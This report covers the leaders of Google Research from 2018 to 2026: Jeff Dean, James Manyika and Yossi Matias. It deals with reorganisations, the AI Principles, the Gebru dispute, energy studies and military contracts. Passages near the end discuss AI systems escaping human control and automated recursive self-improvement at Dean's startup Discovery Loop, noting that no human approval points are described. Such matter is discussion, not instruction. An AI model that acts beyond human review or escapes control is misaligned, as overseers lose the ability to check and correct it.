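# The leadership of Google Research: Jeff Dean, James Manyika and Yossi Matias

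## What Google Research is and who has run it since 2018

Google Research studies computer science and applies it to fields such as health, climate and the natural sciences. It is one of Google's two large research organisations. The other, Google DeepMind, builds Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products.

Three people have led Google Research since 2018. Jeff Dean, an engineer who joined the company in its first years, ran it along with the rest of Google's AI work until 2023. James Manyika, who came from the consulting firm McKinsey, has overseen it since then. Yossi Matias, a computer scientist who led Google's research and development centre in Israel, has headed it under Manyika since 2024. The job is smaller than it was when Dean held it and ran Google's main deep-learning team. Google Research no longer builds the company's large general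 models.

### What it works on, and what it leaves to Google DeepMind

The present division of labour dates from April 2024, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reorganised the company's AI teams. In his memo to staff, *Building for our AI future*, Pichai gave Google Research three areas: computing systems, including quantum computing; the foundations of machine learning and algorithms; and "applied science and society". The work in these areas is very varied. Google Research's staff page *Yossi Matias* lists recent results including a method for making language models generate text faster (speculative decoding), an algorithm for quantum computers, a system for forecasting floods, and AI tools for scientists and doctors.

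All work on building large models moved to Google DeepMind. Pichai wanted "compute-intensive model building in one place", partly so that Google's product teams would know where to go for a model. Six months later the team behind the Gemini app moved there too, so that it could work alongside the people who train the models. Google announced this second move in *The AI opportunity*.

Google DeepMind builds Gemini and shares the testing with a central Trust and Safety team, which is part of neither Google DeepMind nor Google Research. Google Research uses the models more than it makes them. For example, the video version of AMIE, its experimental system for medical consultations, runs on Gemini. Google Research and Google DeepMind work together, and Pichai said in 2024 that they would continue to, but the head of Google Research does not decide how to train Gemini or when to release it.

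### 2018: Dean's appointment and the AI Principles

Until April 2018, John Giannandrea ran both search and AI at Google. On 2 April, Engadget (2018) reported that the company had split his job between Ben Gomes, who took over search, and Dean, who took over AI while continuing to lead Google Brain, the deep-learning team. Giannandrea had reportedly wanted more hands-on technical work, but within two days Meyer (2018) reported in *Apple Just Poached Google's AI Chief. Now Maybe Siri Will Get Smarter* that he would run Apple's AI strategy.

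The change put Google's AI projects under one leader, and "Google AI" became the public name for much of the work. Dean also came to oversee health. When he gave up the post in 2023, he was senior vice president of Google Research and Health, according to Android Central's *Google to accelerate AI efforts with newly combined team*.

Dean took over in the middle of a dispute about military work. In March 2018 Gizmodo had revealed that Google was helping the US Defense Department develop AI to analyse drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. Google said the technology was for "non-offensive uses only", according to Global News, which also printed a protest letter that staff had sent to Pichai. The signatories wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked Pichai to cancel the project and adopt an enforceable policy that neither Google nor its contractors would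 ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 employees had signed by April, and about a dozen were resigning by mid-May, according to Fortune (2018), which cited earlier coverage in the New York Times and Gizmodo.

Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June 2018, about two months after Dean's appointment. He described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", as quoted at the time in Becker's Hospital Review's *The 4 types of AI Google says it won't develop*.

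The document has two parts. Seven objectives come first in Google's *AI Principles*. The company's AI should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, meet safety standards in design and testing, stay accountable to people, protect privacy by design, keep to high scientific standards, and go to uses that accord with the principles themselves. For that last objective Google set out four things it would weigh:

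- the main purpose of a technology, and how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use
- whether the technology is unique or already widely available
- the scale of its likely effect
- whether Google is supplying a general tool, integrating a tool for a customer, or building something to order.

The second part ruled things out. Google said it would not design or deploy AI in four areas:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks)
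- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance in violation of internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

This fell well short of the staff letter, which had asked Google to build no warfare technology at all. Google barred weapons, but defined them by their principal purpose, so it could still work for military customers. It is not clear that the text would even have excluded Project Maven. Software that picks out objects in drone footage helps a military to see, and whether it "directly facilitates" injury depends on what the military then does and on how strictly one reads the phrase. The ban on overall harm left Google to weigh the benefits against the risks. *Google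 Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) criticised this vagueness in its headline.

Still, the weapons and surveillance clauses were public commitments in fairly plain words, and outsiders could hold Google to them. Google removed them in February 2025.

### 2022 and 2023: Manyika arrives, and later takes on research

Google hired Manyika in January 2022 as its first senior vice president of technology and society, reporting to Pichai. The company told Engadget that he would examine how technology affects society and help shape Google's views on subjects such as AI, the future of work and sustainability (*Google's new senior VP will explore technology's impact on society*). Karombo (2022) also described a technology and society department, although the headline, *Zimbabwean James Manyika to head up Google's tech dept*, suggests a bigger role. Dean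 remained in charge of research for another fifteen months, although some accounts say Manyika was hired in 2022 to run it.

The mistake probably comes from later biographies. Stanford HAI's *James Manyika*, for example, gives him the combined title of senior vice president for research, technology and society and says that he oversees Google Research. Both statements are correct for the years after April 2023, but not for when he started.

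Until April 2023 Google had two leading AI laboratories. Google Brain was part of Google Research, and DeepMind was a London company led by Demis Hassabis and owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. On 20 April Pichai merged them into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. Alba and Love (2023), reporting the merger, wrote that Google was trying not to fall behind in the AI race.

The announcement, by Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*, also settled what would happen to everyone else:

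- Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai. He was to advise both Google Research and Google DeepMind, help set the direction of AI research, and lead the most important technical projects, beginning with a series of "powerful, multimodal AI models". These became Gemini.
- Google Research, without Brain, went to Manyika "along with his existing Tech & Society teams". That wording confirms that research was an addition to the job he already had.

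Pichai called Dean's new role "elevated". It brought him closer to the models that mattered most to the company, but he no longer ran a large organisation, and Hassabis took on day-to-day responsibility for general AI systems.

Manyika's new organisation had lost its best-known team but still worked on many subjects. Pichai's list included the theory of algorithms, quantum computing, security, privacy, health, climate and "responsible AI", Google's name for work on fairness, safety, privacy and the social effects of AI systems. For the next twelve months, some of the people whose job was to look for problems in Google's AI worked under Manyika.

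### 2024: Matias takes over, and the Responsible AI teams leave

The memo of April 2024 ended that arrangement. Pichai wrote that he was moving "Responsible AI teams in Research" to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the work of building the models. He didn't name the teams or give any numbers. He mentioned no exceptions, so the natural reading is that he meant all the teams in Google Research that went by that name. He added that other responsibility teams had recently moved to the central Trust and Safety team, where Google was putting more money into testing and evaluating AI. He didn't say where those teams had been before.

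A reasonable argument for the move is that people who study a model's faults can do more about them if they sit with the engineers who train it. Pichai argued that the change would make accountability clearer at each stage. But the teams lost some independence, because they now belong to the organisation that has to ship the model, whereas before they worked for a different senior executive. Which effect was larger depends on how Google DeepMind treats its own reviewers.

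Since April 2024, the leaders of Google Research have not directed the training of Gemini or the Responsible AI teams closest to it. When Manyika speaks about the safety of Google's models, he is a senior executive near Pichai in the company's hierarchy describing work that other people run.

Google Research continued to study the faults of language models, however. Matias's list of publications includes a 2026 test of 32 models with 2,156 questions in 12 languages. The questions covered matters such as laws and measurements, where the right answer depends on the country. The models tended to give answers that fit the United States, even when the question was in another language. Such work can inform what Google DeepMind does with Gemini, but it does not give the researchers a say over releases.

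At the same time, the teams for computational photography and for AI that runs on phones also moved to a new division for platforms and devices. This left Google Research with the three-part mandate described above. Pichai presented this as a gain in clarity, calling it "a clear and distinct mandate" for fundamental and applied computer science.

He also gave the organisation a full-time head. Manyika, who had headed Google Research directly until then, would continue to oversee it as part of a portfolio that had grown to include Labs, where Google tries out experimental products. Matias would be "the dedicated leader reporting to him". Matias had joined Google in 2006 to lead its development centre in Tel Aviv and later took charge of all its development work in Israel. Globes reported on 18 April 2024, in *Google Israel R&D head Yossi Matias moving to global role*, that he would move to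 the headquarters in Mountain View, California.

### August 2026: new leadership at Google DeepMind

The next large change was at Google DeepMind and did not alter Google Research. On 5 August 2026, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis was giving up the daily running of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He is responsible for developing the Gemini models, for frontier AI research, and for the Gemini app and developer teams. Nobody took the title of chief executive. In the same message, Pichai announced that Dean was leaving to start a company.

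The changes came at a difficult time for Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that the laboratory had missed several release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, and that in a single week in June Google had lost one of Gemini's leaders to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Staff were also protesting against an April deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Three engineers told Nolan that the reshuffle moved power from London to Mountain View and drew the laboratory further into Google. A company spokesperson disputed this and said that Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. A spokesperson also denied that Hassabis's move and Dean's exit were connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

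It is unclear how much changed in practice. The Information argued that the news did not mean much because Kavukcuoglu was already running Google DeepMind day to day. Hassabis's own note fits that account. He wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while". The loss of the chief executive's title is harder to dismiss, since the head of the laboratory now ranks as one of Pichai's senior vice presidents, as Manyika does.

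Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned Manyika, Matias or Google Research in these messages, and Manyika and Matias have kept their posts. *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says* (Capelouto, 2026) still gave Manyika his full title on 22 September, and *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* (Kanchwala) described him as senior vice president on 5 October. Google Research's staff page still listed Matias as its head at the start of December. Dean's duty as chief scientist to serve both Google Research and Google DeepMind has lapsed, and Pichai did not say whether Hassabis's new title at Alphabet carries the same duty.

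## Jeff Dean: head of Google AI from 2018, chief scientist from 2023, departure in 2026

Dean came to the job from engineering. He and his colleagues had designed much of the software that lets Google spread one computation over thousands of machines, and he had co-founded Google Brain in 2011. As head of AI, he wanted more general models and cheaper chips to run them on, and he wanted researchers to use both for health and science.

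### Priorities as head of AI

Dean recalls on his staff page, *Jeffrey Dean*, that he used to write a long public review of Google's research early each year. The January 2022 review, *Google Research: Themes from 2021 and Beyond*, put more capable, general-purpose models first. At the time, most AI systems did a single job, such as translating text or labelling photographs, and engineers usually trained a new model for each one. Dean proposed a system called Pathways, in which one model would learn thousands or millions of tasks, draw on old skills to pick up new ones, and use only the relevant part of its network for each task.

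Google partly achieved this. In 2022 its researchers used the Pathways software to train PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), on 6,144 chips. PaLM could do many things, but it used its whole network for every word. Google later adopted "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parts at a time. Dean had expected such models to grow more varied and more like biological brains, but he admitted in a conversation with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li in autumn 2026 that most are still quite regular. He also said he had underrated how important programming would become as a skill for language models. A Chinese report, 新浪科技's *Jeff Dean对话李飞飞* (2026), covers the conversation.

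Dean's interest in chips began earlier. In 2013, Google's engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need to double its data centres' computing capacity. Google therefore designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip specialised for neural network arithmetic, and began using it in 2015. Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, a recording of a 2025 talk by Dean, credits him with an instrumental role in the TPU. In the talk, he predicted that AI would reach the level of a junior engineer within a year.

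When discussing science, Dean repeatedly cited the US National Academy of Engineering's list of fourteen "grand challenges" for the 21st century, which includes affordable solar power, better medicines and reverse-engineering the brain. He built his talk at Google's 2019 developer conference around the list, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Jeff Dean details how AI is advancing medicine, chemistry, robotics* (2019). It later appeared in *AI and Science at Google* (Dean, 2024), his slides for a US government advisory committee, and in the plans of the company he left Google to found.

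### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 the most promising route to a general-purpose model was a very large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict which words come next. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, managers under Dean who led the Ethical AI team in Google Research, doubted that Google should keep making these models larger. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which appeared in March 2021.

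Much of the paper is about energy use and training data. Training uses a lot of electricity, and the people most exposed to climate change are often those whose languages the models handle worst. Text from the internet over-represents young people and people in rich countries, so more of it does not mean a wider range of views. Simple filters for offensive words can also remove the writing of minorities who use those words about themselves. Once a dataset is too large for anyone to document, nobody can tell what a model has learned from it.

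The paper's title refers to another of its arguments. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors held that a language model strings words together based on statistics about how they combine, without reference to what they mean. They argued that readers supply the meaning themselves and so may trust fluent text that has no meaning behind it. They wanted developers to weigh the costs before building a model, collect and document data carefully, and put more effort into approaches that do not depend on size, but they did not ask for a ban.

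This last argument about meaning has held up only in part. Chatbots did become known for fluent falsehoods, but "parrot" is a poor description of systems that solve hard mathematical problems. Dean and Li discussed this ability at Stanford, according to 新浪科技. The points about data and cost don't depend on the argument about meaning.

Google requires its researchers to clear papers before submitting them. A manager approved this one, and the group submitted it in October 2020. In November Megan Kacholia, a vice president under Dean, told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru said that she had no chance to discuss the criticisms and that a manager read them to her from a confidential document. She told Google that she wanted to know who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said, and that if it refused, she would agree on a leaving date with the company.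 She also told colleagues on an internal mailing list for women and their allies that their work on diversity documents was achieving nothing.

On 2 December Kacholia answered that Google could not meet Gebru's conditions and accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Kacholia said it took effect immediately because Gebru's message to the mailing list was inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. Gebru announced that Google had fired her.

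Dean explained the decision in an email to staff, which he then published. He wrote that reviewers had been given one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper was submitted before they had responded. He also said the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. He wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google respected her decision to resign.

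Dean has a fair case. An employer may ask for balance in a paper that carries its name, and someone who says she will leave unless certain conditions are met has to expect that the employer may refuse. But Gebru's colleagues replied that nearly half of the papers in the review system arrived with a day's notice or less, and Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive disclosures but never for the quality of the literature review. Authors can also add missing references. Gebru had offered to negotiate a departure date, but Google chose one for her and cited a separate offence. That is closer to a dismissal than a resignation, even if she had first raised the possibility of leaving.

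About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outside supporters signed a protest letter. A week later, Pichai apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at Google, but he did not say that the decision was wrong. On 23 December, Reuters reported that Google had begun an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race or gender. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The report made it harder to see the handling of Gebru's paper as routine quality control.

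Mitchell had meanwhile used a script to search her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Most employers forbid copying such material, whatever the motive. Her supporters saw her as a manager collecting evidence of discrimination, and both accounts may be true.

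On the day Google dismissed Mitchell, Dean told staff about changes that followed an internal inquiry, whose findings the company did not publish. Google would tie part of senior executives' performance reviews to diversity goals, handle sensitive departures under new procedures, and make its review of papers clearer. Dean said he regretted the effect of Gebru's exit on Black and female technologists. A day earlier Google had put Marian Croak, an engineering vice president, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI. Managers later described a questionnaire that would help researchers judge a project's risk in advance. These steps made the review of papers more predictable, but Google could still block a paper.

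### Energy use

Dean had named energy as one of the paper's weak points, and he later published his evidence. The disputed figure came from Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated in 2019 that one Google project had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors repeated it. The project used neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the best.

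In April 2021 Dean, the computer scientist David Patterson and seven others recalculated it in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. They multiplied the hours of training by the number of processors and the average power of each, added the overhead of the data centre, and multiplied the result by the carbon emitted per unit of local electricity. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, took about 10,000 processors 14.8 days at 330 watts each. With a 10 per cent overhead, it used 1,287 megawatt-hours, which would emit 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide at the average US emissions rate for electricity.

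Using Google's own records, they calculated that the architecture search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than Strubell's estimate. Roughly a factor of five came from Google's more efficient chips and data centres. The rest arose because the search had tested designs on a small model, while Strubell and colleagues, who did not have access to the records, had assumed a full-sized one. Dean was therefore right that the number was far too high, but Google published the correction four months after Gebru left, so she could not have cited it.

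The sequel, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), turned the finding into a forecast. Patterson, Dean and their co-authors listed four ways to save:

- a more efficient model, such as one that uses only part of its network at a time (5 to 10 times less energy)
- chips designed for machine learning (2 to 5 times less)
- an efficient cloud data centre in place of a typical one (1.4 to 2 times less)
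- a location with clean electricity (5 to 10 times less carbon for the same energy).

The gains multiply, cutting energy use by a factor of up to 100 and carbon emissions by a factor of up to 1,000. The group's main example compared a 2017 language model on ordinary hardware with a better design four years later on Google's newest chips in Oklahoma. The newer model used 83 times less energy and emitted 747 times less carbon. The group also reported that machine learning had stayed below 15 per cent of Google's energy use in each of three years, with about three fifths of that going to running models and the rest to training. They concluded that total emissions from training would fall if everyone adopted the four practices.

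The argument is weakest where it extends from one model's emissions to total emissions. It compares models on the same task, but developers have generally used efficiency gains to build bigger models. Machine learning's share of Google's energy use was steady, but the amount it used still grew because Google's total was rising. The calculation also leaves out the carbon emitted in making the chips.

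Google extended the argument to everyday use in August 2025, in a study that Dean and Patterson co-wrote. The median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, produced 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide and evaporated 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. Google counted idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling, which many earlier estimates had left out, as well as the AI chips. Energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year.

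Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and the energy researcher Alex de Vries-Gao objected that the water figure excludes the water that power stations use, which can be the larger part. Google's purchases of clean power lower the carbon figure, so it can be less than the emissions of the grids that feed the data centres. Google also gave no average and no figures for images or video. It didn't give the number of prompts either, so nobody can work out a total from the median.

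According to Google's environmental report for 2024, the company's data centres used 30.8 million megawatt-hours that year, 27 per cent more than the year before and more than twice the 14.4 million of 2020. Emissions from data-centre energy fell by 12 per cent in 2024 as clean power came online, which supports Dean's point about the value of location and supply. The company's overall emissions were still 51 per cent higher than in 2019.

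A billion median prompts a day would use about 88,000 megawatt-hours a year, less than 0.3 per cent of the data centres' electricity. That is too little to explain the growth, which must come mainly from other work, such as training, video, AI in search, cloud customers and non-AI services. The 2025 study covers none of this work. Dean's measurements of efficiency are sound, but consumption did not fall.

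### Advanced AI, weapons and surveillance

Dean set out his general view of AI's effects in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), written with Patterson again and with Cuéllar, John Hennessy and others. Hennessy chairs Alphabet's board and Patterson has worked for Google since 2016, so with Dean at least three of them had a direct interest in the company. The paper argues against both speeding AI up regardless of the consequences and stopping it. It advises developers to have people and AI work as a team, use AI for drudgery first, and measure results early.

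To protect jobs, they recommend applying AI in fields where demand is elastic. If AI lets a programmer do twice the work and customers then want three times as much software, employment rises, but if they want only 50% more, it falls. The advice can help someone choose a project, but it can't protect people who already work in fields where demand is limited.

The group is also hopeful about misinformation. HLFF's *Shaping AI for the People*, an account of a talk by Patterson, mentions experiments in which AI moderated discussions or weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Patterson also described a friend who argued with a chatbot until he ran out of arguments.

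In February 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dean about more extreme risks. Dean placed himself between people who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and people who see nothing to worry about. He wanted policy and technical safeguards to steer AI away from a future in which computers take control. He called this an engineering problem and compared it to writing aircraft software, a dangerous task at which developers have a good record. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because aircraft engineers can specify what their software should do, test it against that specification and learn from crashes. Nobody can yet write such a specification for a large neural network, and a system that escaped control might leave no chance to learn from the failure.

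Dean has been more definite about weapons. In 2018 he signed a Future of Life Institute pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack people without a human decision. A former colleague confirms that he signed in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

He repeated the position in February 2026, after Google had dropped the weapons clause from its AI Principles. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had given the AI company Anthropic a few days to allow the military unrestricted use of its models. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, Dean opposed both uses in two posts on X and shared the old open letter, as Telecomlive's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed with what Anthropic* reported. He wrote that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment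 and has a "chilling effect on freedom of ...", according to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic-Pentagon clash, Google employees write to company*.

When the government then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", the company sued. On 9 March Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting the company. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) lists him among the signatories. They signed in a personal capacity, so the brief did not commit Google (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google*, 2026). They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness (quoted in Zeff, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*, 2026).

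It took some courage for Google's chief scientist to oppose the Pentagon in court while Google was seeking its business. It is less clear what he did inside the company. The former colleague who had recruited him for the brief also asked him to use his "immense leverage" to stop Google's agreement with the Pentagon, and wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, "I don't think he did". That is one person's impression, and Dean may have objected in private. Google signed the agreement in April, and Dean stayed until August.

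### Discovery Loop

Explaining his departure at a Stanford event about twelve hours after he left, Dean spoke of the focus that a small company allows and said that cloud computing now gives a small, well-funded team the processing power that only giants like Google used to have, according to 刘 (2026), in *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*. He told the New York Times that outside a public company the team could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. 刘 also writes that Pichai reportedly met the founders several times to persuade them to stay.

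He founded Discovery Loop with three Google colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Alphabet invested in the company and supplies computing power. Dean (2026) wrote in *Our Seed Round* that by December the company had 43 staff and had raised $1.2 billion. The individual investors include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI may escape human control, and Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are overblown.

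The "loop" is the research cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, studying the result and trying again. Discovery Loop plans to have AI carry out the whole cycle, running thousands of experiments in parallel. It is starting with machine learning and will apply the results to its own technology first. Dean told Li that digital experiments are easier to automate than work in biology or materials science, where equipment and measurements limit the speed of the work. The project continues the work on architecture search that was at issue in the energy dispute. Ten years ago researchers had to write complicated programs to define what such a search could try, but now they can describe the goal in plain language.

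刘 reports that people and AI propose the ideas together for now, and that Le has said models are still not very good at finding original ones. In early November about 20 improvement loops were running, and Dean's long-term goal was to make experts 20 to 50 times as productive. A month later Dean reported more than 5,000 completed loops and said his staff's productivity was at least ten times what they had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he did not specify.

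A system that improves the AI that runs it could in principle speed up its own progress, which is called recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) lists Discovery Loop among the ventures betting on it. Li pressed Dean on whether such progress has a limit. He distinguished between a system that finds better designs for, say, a model that reads medical scans and one that also becomes a better researcher in the process. Only the second is recursive, and he said it was unrealistic to think it could accelerate without limit, because training runs and experiments take time.

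新浪科技 reports his answer alongside findings from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a set of measurable tasks, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. It also found that AI could not yet do major research on its own at the key stages of training. These findings are consistent with Dean's view that the acceleration is real but limited.

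It does not answer the question of safety, because progress can be far from infinitely fast and still be too fast for people to check. Dean gave the example of an experiment that ends at two in the morning. A human would look at the result at eight, while an automated system can analyse it and start the next experiment at once. This saves six hours, but it also means the system takes its next step before anyone has looked at the last one.

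Neither Discovery Loop's home page nor Dean's December post describes any tests for dangerous abilities, limits on what the agents may change, or points at which a person must approve the next step. The company promises AI that will be "a deeply positive, empowering force for humanity". Its stated public purpose is to bring the benefits of science and technology to the world much faster, so its legal form gives the directors no particular reason to slow down. Dean called safety an engineering problem in 2025, but he has not yet published a safety design for a system that works on its own successors.

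## James Manyika: senior vice president for technology and society from 2022

Unlike Dean, who built AI systems, Manyika spent most of his career studying how technology affects people's jobs and incomes. Google hired him for that work and later gave him a research organisation to run.

### The post and Manyika's background

Google faced antitrust lawsuits, tougher regulation and protests over its treatment of employees when it created the post in January 2022. Engadget suggested that an executive who understood such complaints might reduce the risk of a backlash. De Vynck, who profiled Manyika for the Washington Post in 2023, called the job part ambassador and part internal strategist. Manyika presented Google's views to academics, journalists and officials, and told its executives how their technology was affecting the world. Robison (2022) quoted him in *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs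 are accelerating* as saying his job was "not so much to monitor" as to help Google's teams build useful technology responsibly.

As an undergraduate in Zimbabwe, Manyika built a neural network, which was the subject of his first publication, in 1993. He then earned a doctorate in AI and robotics at Oxford, with a thesis on using AI to handle the readings from a vehicle's different sensors. The thesis helped him become a visiting scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where he worked on the mission that landed the Sojourner rover on Mars.

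Manyika spent 28 years at McKinsey and came to lead the McKinsey Global Institute, an economics research arm funded by the firm's partners. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), which he wrote with colleagues there, covered more than 800 occupations in 46 countries. It estimated that existing technology could do about half of the activities people are paid for, but that fewer than 5 per cent of occupations consisted entirely of such activities. After allowing for factors that slow adoption, such as cost, low wages and regulation, it projected that automation would displace between almost none and 30 per cent of the world's working hours by 2030. The midpoint was 15 per cent, equivalent to 400 million full-time workers.

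New demand for things such as health care and buildings could create 555 million to 890 million jobs over the same period. The ranges are wide enough to include very different futures, and the group said it was not making a forecast. It also said the good outcome would require most displaced workers to find new work within a year.

In a Future of Life Institute podcast from those years, *James Manyika on Global Economic and Technological Trends*, he argued against slowing technology down. He said rich countries are ageing, so they can no longer count on a growing workforce and need higher productivity instead. He wanted governments to help workers in other ways, such as letting companies write off spending on training as they already do with spending on machines.

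### "Bold and responsible"

According to De Vynck, the phrase "bold and responsible" came out of months of discussion between Manyika, Pichai, Dean, Hassabis, Marian Croak and a few others, and Google first used it in January 2023. That month, those five signed Google's joint statement *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*, which lists nine ways AI could do harm. For example, a system may not work as intended, spread bias or falsehoods, seem to have abilities it lacks, or make inequality worse. Its makers may also release it too early, and people may misuse it.

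The five also wrote that the AI Principles of 2018 put safety and the avoidance of harm "above business considerations", and that they wanted to shape useful innovation without slowing it down. These promises are hard to keep together, because careful testing takes time and sometimes gives a reason not to release a product.

In May, Manyika (2023) defined the phrase in *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start* as maximising AI's benefits to society while addressing its challenges. He admitted a "natural tension" between the two, but argued that a company can stay bold in the long run only if it is responsible from the start. His best example was Universal Translator, an experimental service that dubs a video into another language and matches the speaker's lips to the new words. It could help students follow a lecture, but also help someone make a convincing fake. Google added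 safeguards and gave access only to authorised partners.

Google treated Bard, its first public chatbot, differently, launching it in March 2023 in a rush to catch up with ChatGPT. Bard often made things up, but Google offered it to millions of people and labelled it an experiment. The Washington Post found that several chatbots, including Bard, had recommended things like dangerously low-calorie diets. Manyika told De Vynck that being bold "doesn't mean hurry up", and that Google had chosen an older model with more training over a more powerful but unproven one. In Marketplace's *A search for the right balance in building out AI* (2023), he said that half the world thinks Google is too slow and the other half thinks it is too fast, but even if that is true, it does not show that Google's pace is right.

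Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher who had been a visiting researcher at Google, told De Vynck that the phrase "bold and responsible" "just sounds like a slogan". Futurism was also unimpressed by Manyika's remark that "bad things could happen", since it leaves almost any outcome open. Johnson is largely right, because the phrase names two aims but doesn't establish which takes priority when they conflict. It could describe either Google's decision to restrict Universal Translator or its decision to release Bard. Google still uses the phrase, most recently in its *Progress Report* (2026).

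### The AI Principles of 2025 and the Pentagon agreement

In February 2025 Manyika and Hassabis presented new AI Principles on Google's blog. Google had removed the list of things it would not build, including the clauses on weapons and surveillance. It made three broad commitments: to bold innovation, to responsible development and deployment, and to working with others. It promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and said it would go ahead where the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks.

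Manyika and Hassabis argued that since 2018 AI had changed from a specialist research subject into a technology that billions of people use. They also pointed to international competition for leadership in AI. They thought that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for weapons. If democracies need AI to defend themselves, someone has to supply it, and a company with long experience of testing AI may be a better supplier than most. The argument is much less persuasive for surveillance, because the old clause ruled out only surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and a democracy can defend itself without that.

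Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021, told Bloomberg that the company would probably now work directly on technology that can kill people. Human Rights Watch said the change showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law. Google's action supports this objection, because the company needed nobody's permission to drop commitments that staff and the public had relied on for almost seven years.

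Manyika had explained in 2023 why such commitments matter. He grew up in Rhodesia under a white government that repressed the Black majority, and he told De Vynck that he knew what a discriminatory system could do with technology. He mentioned facial recognition and said, "Think of what they could have done with that." Google had promised in the surveillance clause not to build tools for that kind of use.

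In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Axios reported that several employees said publicly they had resigned over the agreement. The old weapons clause might not have prevented the agreement, because Gemini is a general tool. But with that clause in force, Google's staff could have asked how the company would hold the military to a specific, published limit. That question matters more on a classified network, where outsiders cannot see how the military uses the model.

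### Extinction risk and "missed use"

In the same month as his post on being bold, Manyika signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and Croak also signed, as did Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Mustafa Suleyman, who now leads Microsoft's AI work.

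Google's joint statement four months earlier had listed nine dangers but not extinction, which Manyika has rarely discussed since. In *Google's SVP of research, technology and society*, Manyika (2024) wrote about factual errors, bias, misuse, election misinformation and the labour market. In a long interview with the journalist Casey Newton in May 2026, published by Platformer as *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, he said that people need to be "very thoughtful" about biological risks and that AI still has many gaps and problems. He also said that he tends to describe the exciting possibilities to pessimists and the complications to optimists.

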